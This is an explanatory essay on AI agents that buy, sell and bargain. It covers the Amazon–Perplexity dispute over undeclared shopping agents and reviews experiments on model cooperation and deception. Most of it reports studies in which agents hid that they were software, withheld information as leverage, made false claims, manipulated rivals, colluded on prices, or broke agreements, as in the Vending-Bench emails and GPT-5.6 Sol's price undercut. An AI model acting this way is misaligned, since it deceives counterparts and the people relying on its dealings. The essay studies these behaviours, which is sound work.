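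Still, agents that know only each other's cards cannot use FairBot's method, so they have to rely on reputation or outside enforcement. A card's issuer can sign it digitally, but the signature proves only who issued the card, not that the agent can do what the card lists or will deal honestly.

### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a label stating what software is asking for a page. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

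Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that it requires AI agents to identify themselves and that other companies had respected its right to control access. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of designing Comet to make the assistant's activity look like Google Chrome's. Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, which would explain some resemblance but not why Perplexity declined to add a distinguishing label.

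Amazon compared Comet with food-delivery apps, which restaurants can refuse to work with. It said companies that make purchases for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions". In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) also complained that Comet did not let shoppers add products to an existing delivery, and that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

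Perplexity answered that an assistant acting for a user is part of that user's own activity, unlike a crawler or scraper. The company compared a ban on Comet to a ban on hiring an employee, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity also said Amazon sued over advertising revenue, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertisements, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

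Amazon and Perplexity both have a commercial interest in whether Perplexity labels its assistant. If it did, Amazon could block the assistant, and Amazon has a shopping assistant of its own, as *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* pointed out. But Amazon's security concerns may still be valid despite its interest in advertising, and a shop may have good reason to want to know when software is operating a customer's account.

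A federal judge in California sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. An appeals court soon paused the order, and on 4 August it threw the order out. Its decision turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under federal and Californian anti-hacking law. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the mechanism that the judges considered:

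1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's own computer carries out the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They limited the decision to these facts, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

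In September the appeals court rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

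The August decision settled who was gaining access, but not whether an agent has to identify itself to the sites it visits.

### Whether agents have a reason to hide that they are agents

Amazon had a similar dispute with Meta over Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September 2026. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment details, and that its browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

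Websites can list software they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, though the file cannot enforce the request. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's file named 99 agents it wanted to keep off the entire site, including one of Google's shopping agents. Meta's documentation gave no label for its agent Muse, so Amazon had no name to list. An agent that declares itself to Amazon may therefore lose access that an undeclared agent would have, at least until Amazon detects the undeclared one. Amazon detected Muse and began blocking it on 20 September.

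Unravelling does not work here, because a shop cannot assume the worst about every visitor that sends no agent label. Many are human customers whose business it wants. An undeclared agent can pass as one of them, so it is not automatically penalised for failing to identify itself.

There are other cases like Comet and Muse. Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for the *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default, to users or third parties, that it is an AI. Websites could recognise seven of the agents by their stable user-agent strings and published network addresses. Six used browser-like strings and addresses that made their traffic resemble a person's.

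Missing documentation does not prove concealment, because a developer may not have described what its agent does. The six agents with humanlike traffic are better evidence. Together with the Amazon disputes, they suggest that developers have an incentive to hide an agent's identity, because the counterpart would act on that information. This incentive is separate from the ordinary confidentiality of the Agent2Agent protocol.

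They still hide fairly little. A shopper who uses Comet or Muse logs in to her own account, so Amazon knows who is paying and can hold her to its terms. She is the agent's principal, and Amazon still has her record as a customer. The agent conceals that software is doing the clicking, and neither dispute concerns lies about a product or a price. Amazon could also remove much of the incentive to hide by offering agents that identify themselves the same terms as people.

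### Identifiers that a counterpart can check

A user-agent string is easy to fake, so several proposals replace it with something harder to copy. Under one emerging standard, Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a public cryptographic key. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. An impostor could use the agent's name but couldn't produce a valid signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests.

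Such a signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but not the principal. A shop could use it to admit or exclude every ChatGPT agent at once, but not to tell a dishonest user from an honest one. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, linked to information about the system that a counterpart could check. This would help someone trace one agent's conduct across several deals, though a principal could still discard a copy with a bad record.

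Tobin South and colleagues (2025) proposed linking the agent to its principal through the login systems that websites already use. One digital token would identify the user, another the agent, and a third would record what the user had authorised the agent to do. A cheat could no longer escape by starting a new copy, so *s* would rise.

Strong identification can also weaken the identified party's bargaining position. If the piano seller's agent knew who the buyer was, it might look up what she had paid for other instruments and estimate her $1,000 limit. She would have reason to avoid being identified even if she had never cheated anyone.

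Friedman and Resnick suggested a way to keep a person's record without revealing their identity. An intermediary would give each person one free pseudonym per market and refuse to issue a second. The intermediary would sign the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature, so even it could not connect the pseudonym to the person. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed similar "personhood credentials" to help websites limit fake accounts.

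An agent could use a pseudonym tied to its principal. The piano buyer would keep her privacy, but she could not escape a bad record by renaming her agent. This would work less well for firms, since someone who needs a new identity can often register a new company. Other agents also could not tell from the pseudonym whether the principal had changed the agent's model or instructions since earning a good record.

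### Duties to identify an agent

Existing disclosure laws mainly protect people. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, a Californian law has prohibited using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale or an election. Neither law expressly requires an agent to identify itself to another agent.

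European financial law comes closer. Since 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules have required stock exchanges to be able to identify which orders algorithms generated, which algorithm created each one and who initiated it. Members of the exchange supply this information by flagging their orders. One piece of software therefore has to identify itself to another, but the information is for the exchange and its regulators, and the trading program on the other side of a deal does not receive it.

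Shopping agents' duty to identify themselves comes mostly from private contracts such as Amazon's Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal points out that this agreement binds the shopper who opened the account and that Meta is not a party to it. Meta decides whether Muse identifies itself, but if it doesn't, the shopper breaks the agreement.

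## Whether competition and training make agents alike

The last premise of the pessimistic argument is that competition removes agents that pass up an advantage, whether or not their owners gave them aggressive aims. If that is right, agents from different developers should become more alike and more adversarial over time.

### The selection argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the evolutionary case for this premise. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others, whether or not they are alive. AI agents can meet all three conditions, because developers build new models on old ones, firms copy designs that succeed, and users drop products that don't. Web browsers have already evolved this way. People abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its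 replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

Even a small advantage can make a rare strategy common. Suppose 1 percent of agents deceive their counterparts and earn 10 percent more than honest agents, and each kind spreads in proportion to its earnings. The ratio of deceivers to honest agents grows by 10 percent in each round of selection, so deceivers make up half the population after about 48 rounds.

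Competition can favor harmful behavior without anyone intending it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because lions that spared them would leave fewer offspring. Hendrycks expects competition among AI agents to similarly favor those with looser constraints. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can do and more, so it should generally do better.

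Extra options help an agent whose surroundings don't react to it, but they can hurt an agent whose counterparts know about them. For example, a seller's agent that could lie about a car's repairs will get lower offers than one that buyers know cannot lie. Hendrycks is also concerned mainly with AI systems that act selfishly towards people, and they might still cooperate with one another.

### Whether agents can see each other's aims

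In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed which preferences survive when randomly paired players act on their preferences, but those preferences spread according to how much the players earn. If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would earn more if everyone adopted it. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the players' earnings.

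The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates the difference. Suppose a share *x* of agents are conditional, meaning they prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. The rest are selfish and always defect.

- If agents can see each other's preferences, conditional agents spread however few there are at the start, just as FairBot can among defectors. They earn 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x* on average, while selfish agents earn 1.
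- If preferences are hidden and conditional agents cooperate on trust, they earn 3*x*, while selfish agents earn 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*. Even when 90 percent of agents are conditional, they earn 2.7 and the selfish ones earn 4.6. Selfish agents spread until trust no longer makes sense, and everyone defects.

Dekel and colleagues also found that even a small chance of observing preferences can destabilise an inefficient outcome. Suppose conditional agents normally defect, but with probability *p* two of them recognise each other and cooperate. They earn 1 against selfish agents and 1 + 2*p* against each other, so a few of them can spread among defectors even if *p* is tiny. This stops working if selfish agents learn to fake the sign that conditional agents use to recognise each other.

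The premise about competition therefore depends on the one about credibility. When agents cannot see each other's aims, selection favours an equilibrium of whatever game they are playing. That equilibrium is mutual defection in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, but disclosure in a market where sellers can cheaply prove the quality of their goods.

### More than one stable outcome

Agents could also converge in one market and end up behaving differently from those in another. Suppose that agents meet for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that each either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The table shows the total payoff to the agent on the left:

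| | Counterpart plays tit-for-tat | Counterpart always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defects** | 14 | 10 |

Agents that play tit-for-tat earn more on average than defectors once they make up more than about 6 percent of all agents. Below that share, defectors earn more. Two markets with the same rules could therefore settle on opposite behaviour if they started with different mixes of agents.

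*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the timing and scale of an AI system's release may help determine which stable pattern a society reaches. Habits and shared infrastructure can then make a bad pattern very hard to leave.

They also argue that the harder an agent exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the faster the others change it, which makes the exploit less useful. If a lie works on today's buying agents, their developers have a reason to train the next ones to catch it. An experiment with counterparts that don't adapt may therefore overstate how much a deceptive agent would gain in the long run.

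According to Trivedi and colleagues, developers still train models mostly on targets that do not respond, such as stored text and fixed tests. If so, most current models have had little direct training against rivals that adapt to them, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what such competition would produce.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to win customers, voters and attention. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, chose between them.

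One training method simply taught the model to write more like the version that the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. El and Zou then compared trained and untrained models on new material, with GPT-4o checking for harmful content. These are the results for the method that used comments:

| | Trained model's win rate against untrained (%) | Messages with false or misleading claims before training (%) | After training (%) |
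|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Some of the false claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

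The gains in persuasion may apply to real people. When people compared sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

It is less clear that the false claims made the messages more persuasive. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by more than half, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but it won only 50.1 percent of comparisons. Llama won 56.3 percent, though its rate rose only from 2.28 to 2.41 percent. On social media, Llama became more popular and more accurate. The simulated people saw only the messages, so they could not check a claim, return a product or avoid a seller who had misled them. Although the models therefore faced no penalty for false claims, most messages contained none.

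On social media, the two models did become more alike in their rates of disinformation, which started at 1.7 and 7.8 percent and ended at 4.8 and 5.5 percent. But the gap between their rates of populist rhetoric widened from 3.7 to 4.9 percentage points. With only two models, either change could be a coincidence.

The experiment also gives little direct evidence about how agents treat each other, because the competing writers never dealt with one another and their audiences were humans simulated by a model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a model by rewarding it only for its share of the gains, and it became less honest with the agents it bargained against.

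### How alike current models are

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' models. In it, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, making 826,990 decisions over 51,906 trials. The games included auctions, bargaining, trust games and ten tests of cooperation, four of them versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and stated the number of rounds.

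The models were similar in competitive skill, scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordinating with a partner and from 0.54 to 0.90 for reasoning several steps ahead. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas.

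The highest and lowest figures come from different experimental designs. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each pairing. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The larger models may have met more cooperative opponents, but this can't explain most of the gap, because after an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2.1 percent.

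"Converge" in Affonso's title means that the models resembled one another when tested. To find out whether they are becoming more alike, one has to compare successive generations. The table shows how often models in three product lines cooperated, in percent:

| | Oldest tested | Next | Newest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Mini models** | 50.3 (GPT-4o) | 38.5 (GPT-4.1) | 6.3 (GPT-5) |
| **OpenAI's Nano models** | 15.1 (GPT-4.1) | 1.5 (GPT-5) | |
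| **Google's Flash models** | 8.3 (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8 (Gemini 3) |

OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over successive generations, although part of that drop comes from comparing a Mini model with a smaller Nano one. Google's Flash models started lower but rose, and the gap between the two companies' small models ended up wider than it had been at first.

Larger models followed neither trend. OpenAI's rate fell from 53.7 percent with GPT-4.1 to 23.0 with GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 with GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56.2 percent with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation, but this holds mainly for Anthropic, whose four larger models all scored between 69.0 and 71.5 percent. The scores of OpenAI's eight models spanned nearly three quarters of the whole range.

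These swings are a problem for the selection argument, which requires later versions to resemble earlier ones. Suppose half of all agents use a model that cooperates 60 percent of the time and half use one that cooperates 20 percent of the time, so the average is 40 percent. If the more cooperative model's share grows to 60 percent, the average rises to 44 percent. If an update then lowers that model's rate by 32 points, as happened between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the average falls to about 25 percent. Retraining has a larger effect than competition in this example. Developers probably don't choose models for how they play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so these changes may be side effects of training for other purposes.

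The models were more alike in how they responded to others. All except Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the opponent cooperated than after it defected. Eight of the nine larger models cooperated more than 60 percent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 percent of the time after defection. This is some evidence that agents converge on a conditional policy of treating counterparts as those counterparts treat them.

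### Three ways to play the last round

An agent that knows which round is the last earns more by defecting in it, because no punishment can follow. In a ten-round game, if both players expect defection in round 10, cooperating in round 9 cannot change that, so they have reason to defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning extends back to round 1. Economists call this backward induction. People do not follow it fully, and typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

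Affonso identifies three patterns in the ten-round games:

| | Cooperation in round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates to the end (Claude Opus 4.6)** | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| **Defects in the last round (Gemini 3 Pro)** | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| **Defects throughout (GPT-5 Nano)** | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction. When the Claude models explain their moves, they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. The Gemini 3 models mention trust and reputation until round 9, then switch to talking about strategy and defection.

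Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates (Claude's pattern) earns 30 points, one that defects only in the last round (Gemini's) earns 32, and one that always defects (GPT-5 Nano's) earns 14. Competition against such opponents would therefore slightly favour Gemini's pattern over Claude's, and strongly favour both over GPT-5 Nano's.

The Gemini pattern may not last either. Two agents that defect only in round 10 earn 28 each. An agent that starts defecting in round 9 earns 30 against one of them, while its counterpart earns 25. So selection could move the first defection earlier and earlier, much as backward induction predicts. But agents would have to know when their dealings will end, and firms that trade regularly often don't.

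### How far the games can be trusted

These were stylised games played only for points, and developers have since released newer models. Each larger model's cooperation rate is based on only 56 to 90 trials. Affonso had planned to vary the cover stories and goals in the prompts but did not do so at scale. The main measure of cooperation records moves rather than messages, so it cannot show whether an agent is open or deceptive.

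The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives reasons to doubt such tests in general. Models have probably read about the Prisoner's Dilemma in training, can react to irrelevant wording, and may notice they are being tested. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its goal, in which case a more capable agent might not cooperate. The foundation recommends testing separate properties instead, such as whether an agent will help others at its own expense, whether it prefers others to do badly, and whether it can protect private information.

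### Agents that learned to cooperate during play

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play two games repeatedly. In the resource-allocation game, each agent paid its bid and received a share of a fixed resource in proportion to that bid. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, they both bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the resource each but earn 0.9. An agent that expects its counterpart to bid 0.1 could earn about 1.2 by bidding roughly 0.35.

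The agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. But Yao and colleagues had told them in the prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone, and had advised them to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. When the researchers told agents to maximise their payoff for the current round only, the agents played the Nash equilibrium.

In the quantity-setting game, two agents began at the Nash equilibrium, producing 5 units and earning 25 each. One reduced its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75 and earned about 28. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other raised its output, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Cooperation broke down near the end, and in the final round one agent chose the quantity that was best for itself alone. This resembles the last-round defection that Affonso found in Gemini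 models.

When there were more than two agents, they learned to cooperate if they saw each other's choices, but behaved erratically if they saw only the total, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs. Yao and colleagues infer that the agents were reasoning partly about fairness, which requires knowing what each of the others did. The agents also abandoned cooperation when some stood to gain much more than others.

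### Agents that did not help when helping was free

An agent may fail to cooperate without aiming to harm anyone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave tasks to ten copies of a model. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents that always asked, shared and submitted promptly would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

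Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.9 percent of that number, but OpenAI's o3 completed only 16.9 percent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents' main job was to share. When software answered all the requests, they had only to ask for information and submit finished tasks. The scores are percentages of the 204 tasks:

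| | Normal | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| **o3** | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it or submitting tasks. In contrast, o3 was good at asking and submitting but did not share readily, and it did almost perfectly once it no longer had to share. The smaller o3-mini answered 94.6 percent of requests in the normal version but did much worse when software made the requests, possibly because it had trouble handling so many.

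The withholding was not adversarial behaviour as defined here, because the agents gained nothing by it, although Yadav and colleagues describe it as sabotage. A small bonus for sharing also reduced the withholding, which would not have happened if the agents had been determined to hurt each other. When senders received 10 percent of a task's value for each piece they shared, o3's output rose by 190.7 percent, from about 34 tasks to 100.

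Indifference is only part of the explanation. In 39.3 percent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". It seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation, although no trade could have earned the group more than sharing the information freely. Hiding the other agents' revenues from o3 raised its output by only 22.1 percent, so a wish to beat them was probably not the main cause.

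Plain instructions also helped. Telling agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and immediately submit finished tasks raised o3's output by 82.6 percent and nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less prompting.

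## Honesty and deception between agents in market experiments

Most of the games above recorded agents' moves but not what they told each other, and Erdogan and colleagues decided what their agents would disclose. More direct evidence about honesty comes from simulated markets in which agents choose what to write to their rivals. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between rival agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Lukas Petersson, one of the paper's four authors, co-founded Andon Labs.

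### A year of competing vending machines

Each run usually has four agents, which manage vending machines at the same spot in San Francisco and compete for the same customers. An agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes out of business if it misses the fee for ten days in a row. It buys stock from outside suppliers, sets its own prices and can see its rivals' prices and stock. The agents can email each other privately and send each other money or goods. An agent's score is its own profit over a simulated year.

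This is a mixed-motive interaction. The agents compete for customers, but they can save money by combining orders to reach a supplier's minimum, and both benefit when one sells surplus stock to a rival that has run out.

The agents had instructions to run a profitable business. Li and colleagues searched 52 archived requests to the models for words about deception or collusion and found none, so nobody had told the agents to lie or warned them not to. The 20 runs used 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

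Li and colleagues called an email misaligned if it made a false factual claim, manipulated or threatened the recipient, or tried to fix retail prices or share out customers. Manipulation included inventing urgency and exploiting a rival's distress. Cutting prices to win customers did not count, and neither did buying stock together. The classification had three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the emails by content, without seeing which models had sent or received them.
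2. The same model listed each email's claims about such things as the sender's prices, stock and past actions, and ordinary software compared them with the simulator's records. An email with a materially false claim counted as misaligned even if it looked innocent.
3. Sonnet 4.6 read a summary of the sender's reasoning from just before it sent the email, and judged whether the agent intended to mislead, manipulate or collude.

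For example, if an agent wrote that it had paid a rival $40 on Monday, the software could check the records for the payment.

### What the 12.6 percent includes

The first two steps flagged 325 emails, or 12.6 percent. Every run contained flagged emails, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. About 87 percent of all emails were neutral, such as greetings, questions and offers to share an order.

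About 65 percent of the flagged emails made false claims, 21 percent involved collusion, and the remaining 14 percent involved manipulation or threats. The headline figure is not a rate of deception, because agents that collude may be honest with each other and a false claim may be a mistake.

The figure also depends on the judge and on which emails count. Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with two other models as judges:

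| Emails that count as misaligned | Share of all emails (%) |
|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one of the three judges | 16.6 |
| Flagged by Sonnet 4.6, the main judge | 12.6 |
| Flagged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.5 |
| Flagged by GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.4 |
| Flagged by all three judges | 7.4 |
| Flagged by the main judge, minus false claims with reasoning that confirmed no intent | 7.5 |
| Flagged by the main judge, minus all false claims | 4.4 |

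The judges usually differed because one had overlooked a checkable claim, not because they disagreed about what was misaligned. The main judge probably missed some misaligned emails too. The researcher who wrote the classification rules sorted 50 emails by hand and considered seven misaligned, but the judge caught only four of those seven from the text. Adjusting for such misses raises the estimate to 18.7 percent, but with so few examples, the plausible range is 6.7 to 55.7 percent.

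Li and colleagues compare their figure for emails with results from other researchers' tests, which were designed to tempt models into breaking rules covertly. In those tests, OpenAI's o4-mini broke rules covertly 8.7 percent of the time and o3 13.0 percent. The comparison is loose because the email figure includes honest mistakes.

### Whether the false claims were lies

A false claim is a lie only if the sender knows it is false. Li and colleagues had a summary of the sender's reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and the main judge confirmed an intention to mislead in none of them. The other judges confirmed it in 4 of 127 emails and 5 of 105.

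Using the same method, the main judge confirmed intent in 33 of the 87 other flagged emails that came with reasoning, mostly in emails about collusion. This makes the result for false claims more informative, although an agent could plan a lie without the plan appearing in a short summary of its reasoning.

Some agents planned to mislead. The main judge found signs of this behind 69 emails that had passed the first two steps, and the other judges found 91 and 131, or between 2.7 and 5.1 percent of all emails. These may not all be lies, because the judges' instructions listed "they don't need to know" as evidence of deceptive intent, and an agent that thinks this may only be withholding information. Some cases seem clearer. In February 2026, for example, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had deliberately misdirected its competitors in the Arena.

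Most of the false claims were about the past, with 137 about payments and 70 about goods that one agent had supposedly sent another. The agents could have checked all of these payments in their ledgers, and in 73 percent of cases they had opened the ledger within the previous simulated day. An agent that reads its ledger and then misstates a payment may be lying, or it may have misread a long list of transactions.

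Checking did not make agents more accurate. Of the claims they made immediately after a relevant check, 44.1 percent were false, compared with 29.1 percent of their other claims. After controlling for the type of claim and the model, this difference could be due to chance.

For goods, the agents had no list of past deliveries, so they relied on memory and notes. They checked their current stock just before 51.4 percent of their false claims about deliveries and 15.9 percent of their true ones. Current stock can't show whether a past delivery took place, but an agent might still check it to reconstruct something it had forgotten or to prepare a plausible lie.

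Li and colleagues argue that the agents were not simply unable to do what they said they would. Agents kept 56.9 percent of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5 percent in neutral emails. But the misaligned emails contained only 58 such promises, and an agent that keeps its promises may still be confused about past events.

The low figure for neutral emails raises a different concern, that senders may never have meant to keep some of these promises. Others were offers that the recipient may have declined. The software could not flag insincere promises because they contain no false statement about the past or present.

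Low stock multiplied an agent's odds of manipulating a rival by 8.6, but its odds of making a false claim by only 1.07. The manipulation estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 39. Still, the results suggest that agents manipulated their rivals when they needed something, but made false claims whether they needed anything or not. If agents lied to gain an advantage, they should have made more false claims when they were short of stock, because they had a lot to gain then by persuading a rival to send some.

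Carelessness therefore explains most of the false claims better than deliberate lying does. A recipient who relies on a careless false claim can lose just as much as one who relies on a lie. But according to the pessimistic argument, agents will lie when it brings them an advantage, and careless errors are not evidence for that. The manipulation and the emails that agents wrote with a plan to mislead are better evidence.

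### When misaligned emails were more common

Whether an agent sent a misaligned email was most strongly associated with how its counterpart had behaved. The odds that an agent's next email to a counterpart would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the counterpart's last five emails was misaligned. At a starting rate of 10 percent, this would raise the rate to about 15.5 percent. The odds were still 1.42 times as high when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, so differences between agents do not fully explain the effect.

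This looks like retaliation, with agents misleading those who have misled them. But two agents that are confused about the same payment may also send each other false accounts of it without retaliating.

Low stock multiplied the odds of misaligned email in general by 1.58, according to the main judge. This result is less secure, because the odds ratios with the other two judges were 1.36 and 1.31, and neither ruled out no effect. The ratio was only 1.10 when Li and colleagues counted just the emails that all three judges had flagged. They also found no link between misaligned email and falling revenue, but they could measure the revenue trend for only 196 emails.

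The odds of an email being misaligned fell by about 10 percent every 30 days during the year. Li and colleagues had expected both lies and errors to increase, because people often defect near the end of a repeated game and language models tend to lose track of long tasks. Perhaps the agents tested each other early and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcy may also have removed some of the worst offenders, but the trend appeared within individual agents too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

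Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a model's capability and its rate of misaligned email. They ranked 12 models' capability by how much each earned when it ran a vending business without competitors. Stronger models did not single out weaker ones either. A sample of 12 is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result does not support the idea that capability alone will make agents either honest or deceitful.

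Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent. Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, had the highest rate, so it evidently did not judge its own emails leniently. The ranking is unreliable, though, because some models sent as few as 21 emails.

In a later round with newer models, one agent broke its word more plainly. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that it and its rivals sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 each, for no less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the proposal would count as collusion, but the false promise would not add to the total.

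According to Vending Times, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that round, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are not rates of dishonesty, because a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break one.

### Stronger and weaker agents trading real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

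Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, including the one that counted, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody knew which model they had.

On average, Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These are large differences for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

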